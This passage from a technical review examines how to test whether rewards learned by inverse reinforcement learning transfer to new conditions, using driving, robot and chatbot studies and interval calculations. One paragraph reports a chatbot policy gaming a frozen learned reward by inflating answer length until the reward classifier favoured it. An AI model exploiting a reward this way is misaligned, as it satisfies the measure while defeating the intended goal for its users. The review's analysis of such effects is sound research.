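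The two selection rules can favour very different environments. Environment design tends to avoid unsolvable mazes, because all policies perform about equally well there and the expected loss is close to zero. But Villin and colleagues' rule often chose them. With no goal in reach, their simulated expert wandered at random, which showed that all the squares it could reach had equal reward. A human expert might give up instead, so this result depends heavily on the model of the demonstrator.

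Additional demonstrators in the same environment can also narrow down the reward. Suppose earlier demonstrators have tried k combinations of state and action, and a new one spends a share α of the time on other combinations. Kim and colleagues show that the new data will rule out some of the remaining rewards if the new demonstrator's stated distance from optimal is less than α/k. With 40 combinations and a share of 20%, the threshold is 0.005. It is this strict partly because Kim and colleagues scale the rewards to add up to 1 over all combinations, which makes the average reward tiny.

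### Tests that no algorithm can be sure to pass

When several rewards fit the demonstrations, a learner needs another criterion for choosing one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, divide existing methods into three groups. The first group picks any reward that fits, which works if it is the right one. The second chooses the policy whose greatest possible loss is smallest, which can be too cautious and hard to compute. The third minimises the average loss over the rewards that fit, weighted by a prior distribution.

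Lazzati and Metelli favour the average. For a fixed policy, total reward is a linear function of the reward function, so the policy's average value over many reward functions equals its value under their average, the centroid. The policy with the smallest average loss is therefore the best policy for the centroid. Lazzati and Metelli derive formulas for the centroid under three models of how experts behave.

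The prior still matters. Lazzati and Metelli show that treating all rewards with values between −1 and 1 as equally likely favours certain behaviour before the learner has seen any demonstrations, because some policies are optimal for more of these rewards than others. They propose priors that favour no policy over another.

Even a neutral prior can't supply missing information. If the weights in the tied-features case can't be negative, those that fit the weekday choices range from (2, 0) to (0, 2). Their average, (1, 1), predicts weekend choices no better than guessing.

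No other algorithm can guarantee a better result. Consider one driver with weights of (2, 0), who cares only about time, and another with (0, 2), who cares only about lights. On weekdays, they behave identically. An algorithm that sees only weekday data must therefore give the quicker weekend route the same probability q for both, but the first driver takes that route 88% of the time and the second 12%. Averaged over the two drivers, the algorithm's expected score is

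½ [log q + log(1 − q)]

This is highest, at −0.693, when q is one half. Any other value of q worsens one driver's score by more than it improves the other's. An own-condition reward would score −0.365 for either driver.

The argument applies whenever two rewards give the training demonstrations the same probability but call for different behaviour in the test condition. No algorithm is guaranteed to pass such a test without an assumption that favours the right reward. In Rolland and colleagues' setting, this happens exactly when their transfer condition fails. It also happens whenever people in the test condition may have a completely different reward, because then weekday behaviour puts no limits on weekend preferences.

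Such a test can still be useful, but a pass depends on the algorithm's assumptions as well as the data. If an algorithm assumes that drivers ignore lights and then predicts the weekend choices, the result supports that assumption. If another algorithm chooses the smallest weights and fails, it may still have made good use of the weekday data. Ranking algorithms by such a test mostly shows which one's built-in preferences suit the test condition.

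### Uncertainty with few conditions

Suppose researchers withhold each of five conditions in turn and run 100 trials of a retraining test in each. The success rates are 0.82, 0.79, 0.61, 0.85 and 0.73, with a mean of 0.76. Treating the 500 trials as independent gives a 95% interval of about ±0.04. But the claim is about new conditions, and only five were tested. The standard deviation of the five rates is 0.095, so the standard error of their mean is 0.042. With five observations, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78, so the interval is about ±0.12, roughly three times as wide.

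Running more trials per condition would barely narrow this interval. If every condition had a true success rate of 0.76, random variation in 100 trials per condition would produce a standard deviation of about 0.043 across conditions. The observed standard deviation is more than twice that, so most of the variation is between conditions.

Even the wider interval is approximate, because it assumes that the five scores are independent. Each reward is fitted to four of the five conditions, so any two rewards share three training conditions. An unusual condition also affects all five scores, once as the test condition and four times as training data.

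If ρ is the correlation between any two scores, the usual formula is wrong by a factor of

√((1 + 4ρ) / (1 − ρ))

With ρ = 0.2, the factor is 1.5 and the interval should be about ±0.18. If ρ is negative, the interval should be narrower than ±0.12. We can't estimate ρ from the five scores alone. The interval also assumes that the five conditions are a random sample of those in which the reward will be used.

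Both splits test the same demonstrations, so researchers should calculate the split gap for each condition before averaging. Suppose the mixed-split success rates for the same conditions are 0.84, 0.83, 0.80, 0.86 and 0.77. The gaps are then 0.02, 0.04, 0.19, 0.01 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.06 and an interval of about ±0.09. The average gap could easily be zero, but reporting only "no significant difference" would leave out the most important result, which is the third condition's gap of 0.19, about three times its own standard error.

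For this reason, researchers should always report the worst condition along with the mean. Someone who uses the reward in the third condition will get a success rate of about 0.61, regardless of the rates in the other conditions. Villin and colleagues judge their methods by the worst environment for a similar reason.

The lowest of several scores tends to be low partly by chance, so interpreting it requires its own interval and some allowance for its having been chosen as the lowest. With 100 trials, the interval is about ±0.10. If all five true rates were 0.76, the lowest observed rate would average about 0.71. The third condition's rate of 0.61 is well below that, so this condition is probably harder for the learned reward and is the first on which to run the extra fits that distinguish the possible causes.

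## Published comparisons scored on recorded behaviour

Scoring a learned reward on existing recordings takes little compute because it doesn't require training a new policy. Five studies of driving, robots and chatbots have done this, but only two report scores for both familiar and new conditions. Neither scores the same test recordings under both splits, so their results do not measure the gap between splits exactly. The score differences are still informative if we can work out what else changed between the two test sets.

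### Driving

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, fitted rewards to recorded traffic at American roundabouts. For non-interactive driving, they used 113 cars driving freely along the same route across a roundabout, 80 for training and 33 for testing. For interactive driving, they used 233 pairs of cars, one trying to merge and the other already on the roundabout, with 150 pairs for training and 83 for testing.

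The reward was a weighted sum of features such as acceleration, jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) and deviation from the speed limit. For interactive drives, it also included two measures of how close the cars would come to each other. Wu and colleagues compared four maximum-entropy methods, which differ mainly in how they estimate Z, the sum over all possible trajectories:

- Their own method generates a sample of plausible trajectories once, before training.
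- CIOC uses the shape of the reward close to each demonstration.
- Opt-IRL uses only the best trajectory under the current weights.
- Guided cost learning (GCL) uses samples from a policy that it trains alongside the reward. Its reward is a neural network that works out its own features.

They then applied the fitted rewards to merging scenes on roads with different layouts. The table gives the average distance in metres between the path a driver took and the path with the highest fitted reward.

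| Test drives | Wu and colleagues' method | CIOC | Opt-IRL | GCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-interactive, seen roads | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 3.73 |
| Non-interactive, unseen roads | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 46.70 |
| Interactive, seen roads | 0.066 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1.53 |
| Interactive, unseen roads | 0.072 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 4.69 |

The best and worst methods are the same in every row. CIOC and Opt-IRL swap places on non-interactive drives, but they are only a centimetre apart on the unseen roads. Wu and colleagues also ranked the methods by the log-likelihood of the test drives, and the order was the same on seen and unseen roads. Someone testing only on the familiar roundabouts would therefore have chosen the same method.

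The seen-road test is a much poorer guide to the size of errors on other roads. On non-interactive drives, the errors of the three methods with hand-chosen features rise by between 0.53 and 0.67 metres, and GCL's rises by 43 metres. Harder roads can't explain most of GCL's increase, since the other methods' errors on the same roads stay below a metre. They could explain much of the other three methods' increases, which are all about the same size. An own-condition reward, fitted to drives on the new roads, would have shown how much of the error was avoidable.

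Wu and colleagues suggest that their training sets were too small for GCL's networks. That would explain GCL's poor results on familiar roads and possibly some of its further drop in performance on new ones.

For interactive drives, the increase in error from 0.066 to 0.072 metres may not be real. Wu and colleagues report a seen-road error of 0.066 metres in their main results but 0.072 metres in a later comparison of sampling schemes, apparently for the same method and data. If the second figure is correct, there is no increase.

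It is unclear why new roads did so much less harm in interactive scenes. Those recordings cover only the period when two cars affect each other, which leaves less time for errors to build up. The training data were also more varied, with merges at several points around the roundabout, whereas the non-interactive drives all followed one route. More varied demonstrations should help determine the weights. Fitting the interactive reward to merges at a single entrance would test whether this variety explains the difference.

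The log-likelihoods also show why a small drop is not a good enough reason to choose a method. On non-interactive drives, Opt-IRL's score falls by 74 between seen and unseen roads, and the score of Wu and colleagues' method falls by 161. Yet Opt-IRL still has the lower score on the unseen roads, −473 against −400. (The size of either drop is hard to interpret, because these scores appear to be totals and Wu and colleagues don't give the number of drives on the unseen roads. The comparison also favours their method somewhat, since the alternative trajectories came from their own sampler.)

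In *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Wu and Lv (2020) trained and tested reward functions on recordings of the same 640-metre stretch of US Highway 101, all from one 15-minute period. They fitted a separate reward to each of 100 cars, which took between 50 and 70 seconds to pass through. They divided each car's track into 50 five-second clips, then drew 35 at random for training and kept 15 for testing.

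The score was the distance, after five seconds, between the car's real position and the closest of the model's three most probable trajectories. It averaged 1.57 metres on training clips and 2.07 metres on test clips. Huang and colleagues call this a slight deterioration and conclude that the rewards are robust in conditions outside the training data.

That conclusion is too strong. Fifty clips of five seconds add up to 250 seconds, about four times the length of the track, so the clips must overlap. If they are evenly spaced, a new one starts roughly every 1.1 seconds and shares almost four seconds with the one before. With 35 of the 50 in training, more than nine in ten test clips come immediately before or after a training clip, and almost every test clip overlaps some training clip. This makes the split close to withholding individual time steps. The reward has only seven adjustable weights,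 which limits how much it can overfit, so the overlap may not have improved the scores much. But the test supports only the claim that a reward fitted to most of a minute's driving also describes the rest of that minute.

A better test on the same recordings would remove the overlap by training on the first 40 seconds of each track, skipping the next five and testing on the rest. Testing on a new road would require recordings from another highway.

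Huang and colleagues also fitted one shared reward to 150 clips from 20 cars and scored it on the same test clips. They don't say whether those 20 cars were among the 100. If they were not, this is a cross-condition test with new drivers. The last column gives the results without a feature that penalises making other cars brake. All figures are in metres.

| Reward | Training clips | Test clips | Test clips, braking feature removed |
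|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the same driver | 1.57 | 2.07 | 2.20 |
| Fitted to 20 drivers | 2.23 | 2.68 | 3.41 |

The shared reward's error is about 0.6 metres larger than that of the driver's own reward. Assuming every car keeps a constant speed gives an error of 4.99 metres. On a scale where this assumption scores 0 and the driver's own reward scores 1, the shared reward scores 0.79. Most of what the individual rewards capture therefore seems to be common to all drivers.

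The 0.6-metre advantage of the individual rewards may overstate how much drivers' preferences differ, because those rewards had also been fitted to the traffic around the test clips. In these tests, the surrounding cars followed their recorded paths unless the simulated car got in their way. When Huang and colleagues replaced the recorded paths with forecasts, the advantage fell to 0.4 metres.

Removing the braking feature adds only 0.13 metres to the error of the individual rewards, but 0.73 metres to the error of the shared reward. Researchers using only the usual random split within each driver could therefore have dropped the feature as nearly dispensable, although it matters a lot when the reward has to work across drivers.

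Both driving studies are from 2020 and used few training drives, so they are more useful for showing how the tests behave than for judging how well current driving models transfer.

### Robot tasks and objects

*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides its test data by both task and behaviour. Its model, VLAC-CUT, estimates from a video of a robot how much of the task is complete. The estimate is 100 for a finished task and negative when things are worse than at the start. The paper uses these estimates to select the useful parts of robots' own attempts. People labelled the progress in the training videos, so this is not IRL, but the same test design would work for a learned reward.

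Zhai and colleagues withheld 3,515 of 28,167 labelled videos. A test task counts as seen if other videos of it were in the training set. A video counts as expert if its labelled progress never falls, and as non-expert if it does, for example because the robot drops something. They kept all camera views of the same attempt on the same side of the split, and the seen and unseen groups contain almost the same number of videos from each source. These precautions make the groups easier to compare than the roads in Wu and colleagues' study.

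The table compares VLAC-CUT with three general-purpose models and three specialised robot reward models (RoboReward, Robometer and Robo-Dopamine). The general-purpose models received selected frames in order and a request to estimate progress. The figures are average errors in estimated progress, so lower is better.

| Model | Expert, seen tasks | Expert, unseen tasks | Non-expert, seen tasks | Non-expert, unseen tasks |
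|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLAC-CUT | 6.4 | 6.0 | 9.6 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10.0 | 10.7 | 15.4 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.9 | 9.4 | 17.9 | 18.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.0 | 9.3 | 18.1 | 18.3 |
| RoboReward | 19.5 | 21.4 | 18.5 | 19.3 |
| Robometer | 20.1 | 20.8 | 22.2 | 22.0 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 27.6 | 29.3 | 30.5 | 31.9 |

VLAC-CUT's errors are slightly smaller on unseen tasks, so withholding a task did not visibly reduce its accuracy. The unseen tasks don't seem to have been easier. Zhai and colleagues did not train the three general-purpose models on either group of tasks, so any difference in those models' errors should reflect the difficulty of the videos. On expert videos, all three models did slightly worse on the unseen tasks.

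But the training set covered almost 14,000 tasks, most commonly picking things up and putting them down, so many of the roughly 1,200 unseen tasks are probably similar to training tasks. The result is good evidence that VLAC-CUT can handle new tasks of a familiar kind, but much weaker evidence that it can handle unfamiliar kinds.

VLAC-CUT's errors depend more on whether the behaviour is expert or non-expert than on the task. They are at least 50% larger on non-expert videos than on expert ones. This comparison doesn't test generalisation to an unseen condition, because 9,185 of the 24,652 training videos were non-expert. It shows that failed and recovered attempts are harder to judge even for a model trained on thousands of them.

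Zhai and colleagues' benchmark always includes both expert and non-expert videos in training, so it can't show how well a model trained on expert videos alone would score on non-expert ones. They give a reason to expect a poor result: a model trained mostly on smooth successes may learn to predict that progress always increases with time. They deliberately recorded dropped objects, failed grasps and recoveries to prevent this, but the benchmark can't show how much those recordings helped.

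A test on expert videos alone would detect the problem poorly. A program that ignored the video and returned the elapsed time would order an expert video's frames almost perfectly, because labelled progress never falls. The three general-purpose models have rank correlations with the labels of 0.98 to 0.99 on expert videos, but only 0.72 to 0.78 on non-expert videos. VLAC-CUT's correlations are about 0.99 on expert videos and 0.83 to 0.84 on non-expert videos.

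A second score is the share of videos in which a model correctly judges whether the task was finished at the end. Gemini 3.5 Flash scores highest on seen tasks, with 88.7% against 83.8% for VLAC-CUT. On unseen tasks, VLAC-CUT scores highest, with 84.8% against 84.7% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, a difference of about three videos out of 1,759.

Zhai and colleagues did not train Gemini on either group, so the results don't show that it relies on familiar tasks. All three general-purpose models score between three and four points lower on the unseen group, so its endings are probably harder to judge. Without those models as a control, the change in ranking would look like a result about generalisation.

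*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) tests a reward learned by maximum-entropy IRL on unfamiliar objects. In one task, a user shows a robot arm how to pack a paintbrush for an art class. The learned reward depends on features such as the distance between the gripper and the paintbrush, so it has no meaningful value for a lump of modelling clay.

GIFT keeps the learned reward function fixed and changes how the new scene is represented. A language model compares the user's demonstrations with trajectories from an ordinary planner and describes what the user seems to want, such as "pack art supplies". It then matches each new object to a training object with the same role, or labels it irrelevant. If it matches clay to a paintbrush because both are art supplies, the reward function scores the clay as a paintbrush.

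Amin and colleagues simulated four tasks, with over 50 objects divided into training and test sets. They scored each method by its pairwise accuracy on trajectories that the user would and wouldn't prefer. They compared GIFT with methods that matched objects by appearance, by similarity of description, or by asking the language model without telling it the user's intent. GIFT beat the next-best method by 20% on packing a backpack and storing things in a drawer, and by 7% on placing a mug and sweeping up a spill.

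These comparisons use only unseen objects, so we can't tell how much changing the objects lowers the scores. If a reward ranks some pairs wrongly, the weights may be wrong or the language model may have matched the objects badly. A mixed split, with familiar objects in new arrangements, would separate these causes, because any errors would come mainly from the weights. But it wouldn't help in choosing between the four matching methods. A paintbrush in the test set would have the same appearance and name as the one in training, so all four methods should give nearly the same score.

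GIFT also shows that passing some tests requires an assumption the demonstrations can't supply. Someone who packs a paintbrush might want art supplies, which include clay, or painting supplies, which don't. The language model chooses between these goals using its general knowledge of what people tend to want, so a high score on unseen objects partly reflects that knowledge.

The choice of unseen objects matters too. For the backpack and drawer tasks, Amin and colleagues included objects meant to mislead, such as a toothbrush, whose name resembles "paintbrush", and a broomstick, which looks a bit like a paintbrush. In a separate test of matching alone, they gave the appearance and description methods the similarity threshold that worked best on the test objects. Tuning on test data would normally make a comparison unreliable, but here it favoured GIFT's competitors, which still made more mistakes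 than GIFT on the misleading objects. GIFT's advantage might have been smaller with a random selection of household objects.

### Chatbot answers for two audiences

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, learned rewards from 4,000 example answers, half written for adults and half for children. Despite the title, the expert who wrote them was a language model, GPT-5.1. The method represents each answer by eight properties: its rated helpfulness and harmlessness, its length, and how much it deals with each of several topics. For each audience, a classifier learns to tell the expert's answers from those of another model, GPT-OSS-20B. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the classifier gives that an answer is the expert's.

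Wiliński and colleagues trained on 80% of the examples and tested on the rest, with no prompt appearing in both sets. The test AUROC was 0.833 for the adult reward and 0.910 for the child reward. The test prompts are new, but both audiences appear in training and each reward is tested only on its own audience, so this is a mixed split over audiences.

Both figures are, in effect, scores for rewards tested on the same audience they were learned from. They would be natural baselines for a cross-condition test, which would apply the adult reward to answers written for children and vice versa. The main results don't include that test, so the effect of leaving out an audience is unknown.

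AUROC might not be the right score for it, either. An adult reward could do well on children's answers by detecting GPT-5.1's writing style, without capturing anything about what suits a child. Comparing only answers from the same model would be safer.

Wiliński and colleagues ran a similar test within each audience. For each of 400 new prompts, they generated 16 answers with GPT-OSS-20B, picked the one with the highest reward and asked another language model whether it was better than a random answer from the other 15. Excluding ties, the chosen answer won 54.1% of the time for adults (95% interval 48.8% to 59.3%) and 62.7% for children (57.2% to 67.8%). These are modest results for classifiers with such high AUROCs, and the adult interval includes 50%. Wiliński and colleagues think the 16 answers were often too alike for selection to help much. The classifiers may also be better at telling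 two models apart than at judging quality.

Wiliński and colleagues tested whether their method transfers by repeating the whole procedure with a different model, Gemma 3-4B, and with a different set of prompts and expert answers. Each time they fitted a new reward and trained a policy on it. After ordinary training on the expert answers, Gemma beat its original version in 50.1% of comparisons, and further training on the learned reward raised this to 61.8%. On the new prompts, a model trained only on the learned reward won 71.7% of comparisons, against 56.1% for one trained only on the expert answers. These results suggest that the procedure is useful in more than one setting, but they don't show whether a particular reward transfers. Testing that would require fitting a reward in one setting and keeping it fixed in the other.

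A ranking score can quickly become out of date once a policy is trained on the rewards. When Wiliński and colleagues froze the rewards and trained a policy on them, its average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (words or pieces of words) because the rewards favoured longer answers. The AUROC on held-out prompts fell to 0.076, so the policy's answer scored higher than the expert's in about 92% of comparisons. The expert answers were the same as before, but the policy now produced answers that the classifiers had not been trained to reject. Refitting the classifiers during training kept the average length near 648 tokens and the AUROC near 0.54.

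## Published comparisons that train a new policy

Six studies trained new policies on learned rewards and measured how well those policies did the task. All six trained the policies in simulation, which made it possible to try goals, bodies or physics that no demonstration covered.

### New starting points and targets

*BC-IRL* gives the most detailed comparison. In its first task, an agent on a 2D plane has five steps to reach the centre. The four demonstrations start from the four corners and together form an X.

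The maximum-entropy fit raises the reward of demonstrated states and lowers the reward of other states that the current policy visits. A neural network that takes the agent's position as input can therefore make the reward high on the X and low everywhere else. An agent that starts between two arms of the X then gets about the same low reward whichever way it moves.

The BC-IRL method judges a reward by the policy it produces. It repeats four steps:

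1. The current policy acts in the environment, and the current reward function scores the states it reaches.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm uses these scores to update the policy once.
3. The method measures the average squared difference between the updated policy's actions and the demonstrator's actions in the same states.
4. It works out how a small change in the reward would have altered the update in step 2, and changes the reward in the direction that reduces the difference in step 3.

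Suppose an agent starts at 0 and takes one step of length θ, while the demonstrator steps to 1. The reward for ending at x is ψx. With θ = 0.4, ψ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, step 2 of the method updates θ to θ′ = 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.5. The squared error is (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25, and its derivative with respect to ψ is 2 × (0.5 − 1) × 0.1 = −0.1. A larger ψ would have brought the policy closer to the demonstrator, so the method raises ψ.

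A maximum-entropy update would also raise ψ here. The two methods differ when the reward is flexible. Step 2 uses the states the policy explores, so the BC-IRL reward has to guide the policy usefully in states off the X as well as on it.

The researchers froze each learned reward and trained new policies on it, first from the demonstrated starting area and then from one that didn't overlap with it. They ran everything with three random seeds. The table gives the final distance from the goal.

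| Method | Policy trained alongside the reward | New policy, demonstrated starts | New policy, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Adversarial IRL (AIRL) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| f-IRL | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| Exact maximum entropy | – | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |

The last four methods use versions of the maximum-entropy objective. AIRL, for example, approximates it by training a classifier to distinguish the demonstrations from the policy's behaviour.

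BC-IRL performs best in both tests of new policies. On the demonstrated starts, f-IRL looks as good as AIRL, but it does much worse on the new ones. The ranking of the methods below BC-IRL on the new starts is uncertain, because the standard errors for AIRL (0.78) and exact maximum entropy (0.62) are larger than their means. The reward from guided cost learning can't train a new policy even from the demonstrated starts, a failure similar to those McKinney and colleagues found in rewards learned from preferences.

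BC-IRL's advantage is much less secure in a second version of the task, where an obstacle blocks the way. The policy trained alongside its reward ended 0.08 from the goal, but new policies ended 0.62 away from the demonstrated starts and 0.79 away from new ones, with standard errors of 0.60 and 0.65. Exact maximum entropy scored 0.83 from the new starts, so the two methods are indistinguishable. (AIRL scored 1.42 in both tests, which shows that a reward can have no split gap and still be useless.)

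One possible explanation is that, while fitting the reward, BC-IRL continues training the previous policy in each round instead of starting from scratch, so the reward only has to improve a policy that is already partly trained. The new policies also trained for only 5 million steps, compared with 15 million during reward learning.

The main experiment uses a simulated robot arm that has to bring its hand within 10 cm of a target. The 100 demonstrations have targets in a cube with 20 cm sides. The test targets come from cubes with sides of 25, 40 and 55 cm, excluding the region used in training. The table gives success rates averaged over three seeds. The "reward" columns show results for a new policy trained on the test targets using the frozen reward. The "policy" columns show results for the policy learned from the demonstrations, tested without further training.

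| Targets | BC-IRL reward | AIRL reward | BC-IRL policy | AIRL policy | Cloned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cube | 1.00 | 0.96 | – | – | – |
| 25 cm cube | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 40 cm cube | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 55 cm cube | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

The two rewards differ by 4 points on the training cube and 44 points on the hardest targets, so a test on the training cube would have identified the better reward but made the choice seem almost unimportant.

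The 25 cm test shows very little about transfer. Every target in that cube is within 9 cm of the training cube, so an arm that reached for the nearest familiar target would succeed.

On the hardest targets, AIRL's own policy did slightly better than new policies trained on its reward, even though the new policies could practise on those targets. Villin and colleagues found the same when demonstrations came from only one environment.

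More demonstrations of the same kind would probably not help AIRL. In tests on the whole 55 cm cube, including familiar targets, AIRL succeeded 38% of the time after learning from 100 demonstrations and 42% after learning from five. The paper's main results list 34% for the 100-demonstration case, which is some indication of the noise. We would expect this pattern if the problem were the narrow range of targets rather than the number of demonstrations.

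### New bodies

*XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) tests whether a reward learned from videos of some bodies can train a policy for a different body. The task is to sweep three blocks into a zone. The four bodies are a two-armed gripper and three sticks of different lengths. The longest stick can push all the blocks at once, and its demonstrations average 48 steps. The gripper often has to move the blocks one by one, and its demonstrations average 111 steps.

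XIRL learns to recognise progress without labels. It takes a frame from one video, finds the most similar frame in another, and then finds that frame's closest match in the first video. Training adjusts the image features so that this last match is the original frame. Frames then match when they show the same stage of the task, even if one body works faster. The reward is the negative squared distance between the features of the current image and the average features of the demonstrations' final frames.

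For the familiar condition, Zakka and colleagues learned the reward from videos that included the body they were going to train. For the new condition, they left out that body and used 3,000 videos of the other three. They repeated this for all four bodies, with five seeds each. In both conditions, policies learned faster with XIRL than with the other learned rewards.

Zakka and colleagues present these results as learning curves, so it is hard to quantify how much withholding a body hurts performance. The bodies also differ in how hard they are to train. The long stick needed 75,000 training steps and the gripper 500,000. A fair comparison is therefore between two rewards for the same body.

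XIRL's test environment is based on MAGICAL, a benchmark that Toyer, Shah and colleagues released in 2020 to test imitation policies both in the setting of the demonstrations and in altered versions of it. MAGICAL doesn't isolate the reward, because a policy that does worse in an altered setting may have learned the wrong goal, or may have learned the right goal but be unable to reach it there. XIRL avoids this ambiguity by training a new policy for the new body.

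In another experiment, Zakka and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm with a reward learned from videos of people pushing an object. They compared this reward with an own-condition reward learned from five recordings of the simulated arm itself. Policies learned faster with XIRL than with the task's own reward, which suggests that the method can also work across the change from a human hand to a robot.

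### New tasks

A reward for one task usually doesn't suit another. *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (Glazer, Navon and colleagues, 2024) therefore splits the reward into two parts. One part describes the task, such as closing a drawer, and is given to the learner. The other, called the common-sense reward, describes how to behave during any task, and the learner has to infer it from demonstrations.

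Each experiment was run five times in Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks for one robot arm. The study introduced two very simple common-sense rewards. One favours a certain hand speed, and the other favours actions of a certain total size. Neither depends on the task, so both should transfer easily.

The first experiment used demonstrations of a single task with a single target. The policy trained alongside the reward learned the desired behaviour, but a new policy trained on the frozen reward did not, even for the same task and target. The correlation between the learned and true common-sense rewards was only 0.18. The demonstrators had learned the behaviour from the true reward, so the task was not too hard to learn.

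Next, they learned a reward from five different targets for each of five tasks, and tested each reward on new targets and on the other four tasks. The table gives the average speed or action size as a share of the desired value. For comparison, the last row shows policies trained on the task reward alone, from a later experiment with a different test task.

| Test | Hand speed | Action size |
|---|---|---|
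| Same task, new targets | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| New task | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| No common-sense reward | 0.40 | 0.52 |

On new tasks, the policies reached a share of 0.56, compared with 0.52 for the task reward alone. Glazer and colleagues describe this as a drop in performance, but the policies behaved about as they would have without any common-sense reward.

The variety of targets seems to have mattered more than the number of demonstrations. The rewards learned from 50,000 demonstrations with five targets worked on new targets, while the reward learned from 60,000 demonstrations with a single target failed on that same target.

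In the last experiment, Glazer and colleagues learned the reward from six tasks with five targets each, and tested it on an unseen task.

| Training reward on the unseen task | Hand speed | Action size |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.32 | 1.57 |
| Task reward and learned common-sense reward | 0.69 | 2.75 |
| Task reward and true common-sense reward | 0.81 | 2.95 |

With the first and last rows as reference points, the learned reward's normalised score is 0.76 for speed and 0.86 for action size. The policies also completed the task at least 98.9% of the time. This is good evidence of transfer, although both "common-sense" rewards are far simpler than what people usually mean by common sense.

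The improvement over the single-task rewards may come partly from having more demonstrations, not just more tasks. With 10,000 demonstrations for each task and target, the last experiment would have used 300,000, six times as many as the previous one. Learning a reward from 50,000 demonstrations spread over the six tasks would show whether the extra data mattered. Glazer and colleagues give no results for this reward on the six training tasks, so we can't calculate a split gap.

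### Missing paths and varied demonstrators

Some experiments that sound like cross-condition tests withhold less than a cross-condition test would. In *Versatile Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Cumulative Rewards*, Freymuth, Becker and Neumann (2021) studied a walker that takes five steps, each up or down, which gives 32 equally good paths. The policy trained during reward learning could represent only ten kinds of behaviour, so it missed many of these paths. Freymuth and colleagues then trained a new policy that could represent 25 kinds and checked whether it found any paths the first had missed.

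One paper compares its method, V-IRL, with a version of AIRL adapted for varied behaviour. Both methods produced good policies during training. A new policy trained with the V-IRL reward found additional paths, while one trained with the AIRL reward mostly repeated the paths the first policy had used. Over five trials, the V-IRL reward was high on all 32 paths, but the AIRL reward did not distinguish the missed paths from random walks.

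However, the 8,000 demonstrations covered all 32 paths, including those that were new to the training policy, so this is closer to a mixed split than to a cross-condition one.

V-IRL would probably fail a true cross-condition test. It builds its reward as a sum of corrections, each of which raises the reward where demonstrations are more common than the current reward predicts. The sum approaches the logarithm of each path's frequency in the demonstrations. If researchers removed every demonstration of one path, V-IRL should therefore give that path a low reward. Such a reward is useful when a familiar route is blocked and others remain, but it doesn't encourage a policy to try a route that nobody took.

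Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, try to make use of the differences between demonstrators. They assume that all the demonstrators share the true goal but have their own habits. A reward fitted to the pooled data may absorb the habits of whoever contributed the most. To discourage this, they add a penalty. For the maximum-entropy model, it is

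λ Σₑ ‖observed features of group e − expected features‖²

where e is a group of demonstrations from one source, the features are averages over trajectories, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A neural network chooses the features, and the penalty favours ones for which a single reward suits every group. Among commuters who take different roads to avoid traffic lights, the number of lights would be a better feature than the name of the road.

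In a small grid, three groups took different routes to the same corner, and one group supplied most of the demonstrations. The ordinary reward overfitted to these demonstrations, while the penalised reward reflected all three routes. Training without one group and scoring the reward on that group's route would have made this a cross-condition test.

Ovinnikov and colleagues ran the retraining test on five simulated walking and running robots, using five seeds. They learned rewards from ten demonstrations per robot, changed physical properties such as body mass and friction, and then trained new policies. Policies trained on rewards learned with the new penalty generally earned more true reward than those trained on ordinary rewards or rewards with a standard smoothness penalty. As the changes in body mass grew, the new penalty helped in three of the five robots and did no harm in the other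 two.

This experiment tests learned rewards under new physics rather than on new demonstrators. The "diverse" demonstrations came from pretrained policies with random noise added to some actions, which poorly imitates people with different habits. The comparison also favours the new penalty. Ovinnikov and colleagues tried four strengths for it and two for the smoothness penalty, then reported the three best for each robot. They seem to have chosen these from the results under altered physics, which would mean they tuned on the test condition.

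### Help from the new condition

*TW-CRL* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the clearest changes in ranking, but its method also benefits most from the new condition. The agent moves through a maze with traps it can't escape. All 35 demonstrations end in the same grid cell. Li and colleagues then trained agents with goals in that cell, in any of three cells, or anywhere in the maze. The table gives the average true return over five runs.

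| Method | Demonstrated cell | Three cells | Any cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| TW-CRL | 253 | 240 | 221 |
| SASR | 196 | 151 | 123 |
| GAIL | 159 | 60 | 55 |
| ICRL | 108 | 40 | 90 |
| MERIT | 51 | 96 | 68 |

TW-CRL's return falls by 13% between the first column and the last. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) trains a policy against a classifier that recognises demonstrations. Its return falls by 65%, which moves it from third place to last. The choice between GAIL and ICRL therefore depends on the test. MERIT's results are noisy, but it does better in both wider settings, contrary to Li and colleagues' statement that all methods decline as the goals spread out.

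Li and colleagues reran the whole method each time the goals changed, so these comparisons do not test frozen rewards. TW-CRL starts from successful demonstrations, then adds the agent's own attempts to its data. It labels states in successful attempts with positive numbers and states in failed attempts with negative ones, giving more weight to states near the end. The reward is a neural network fitted to these labels. Once the agent reaches a goal in a new cell, TW-CRL can treat that attempt as another good example. GAIL's classifier treats everything the agent does as an example of non-expert behaviour, including reaching a goal in a cell that the demonstrations never visited.

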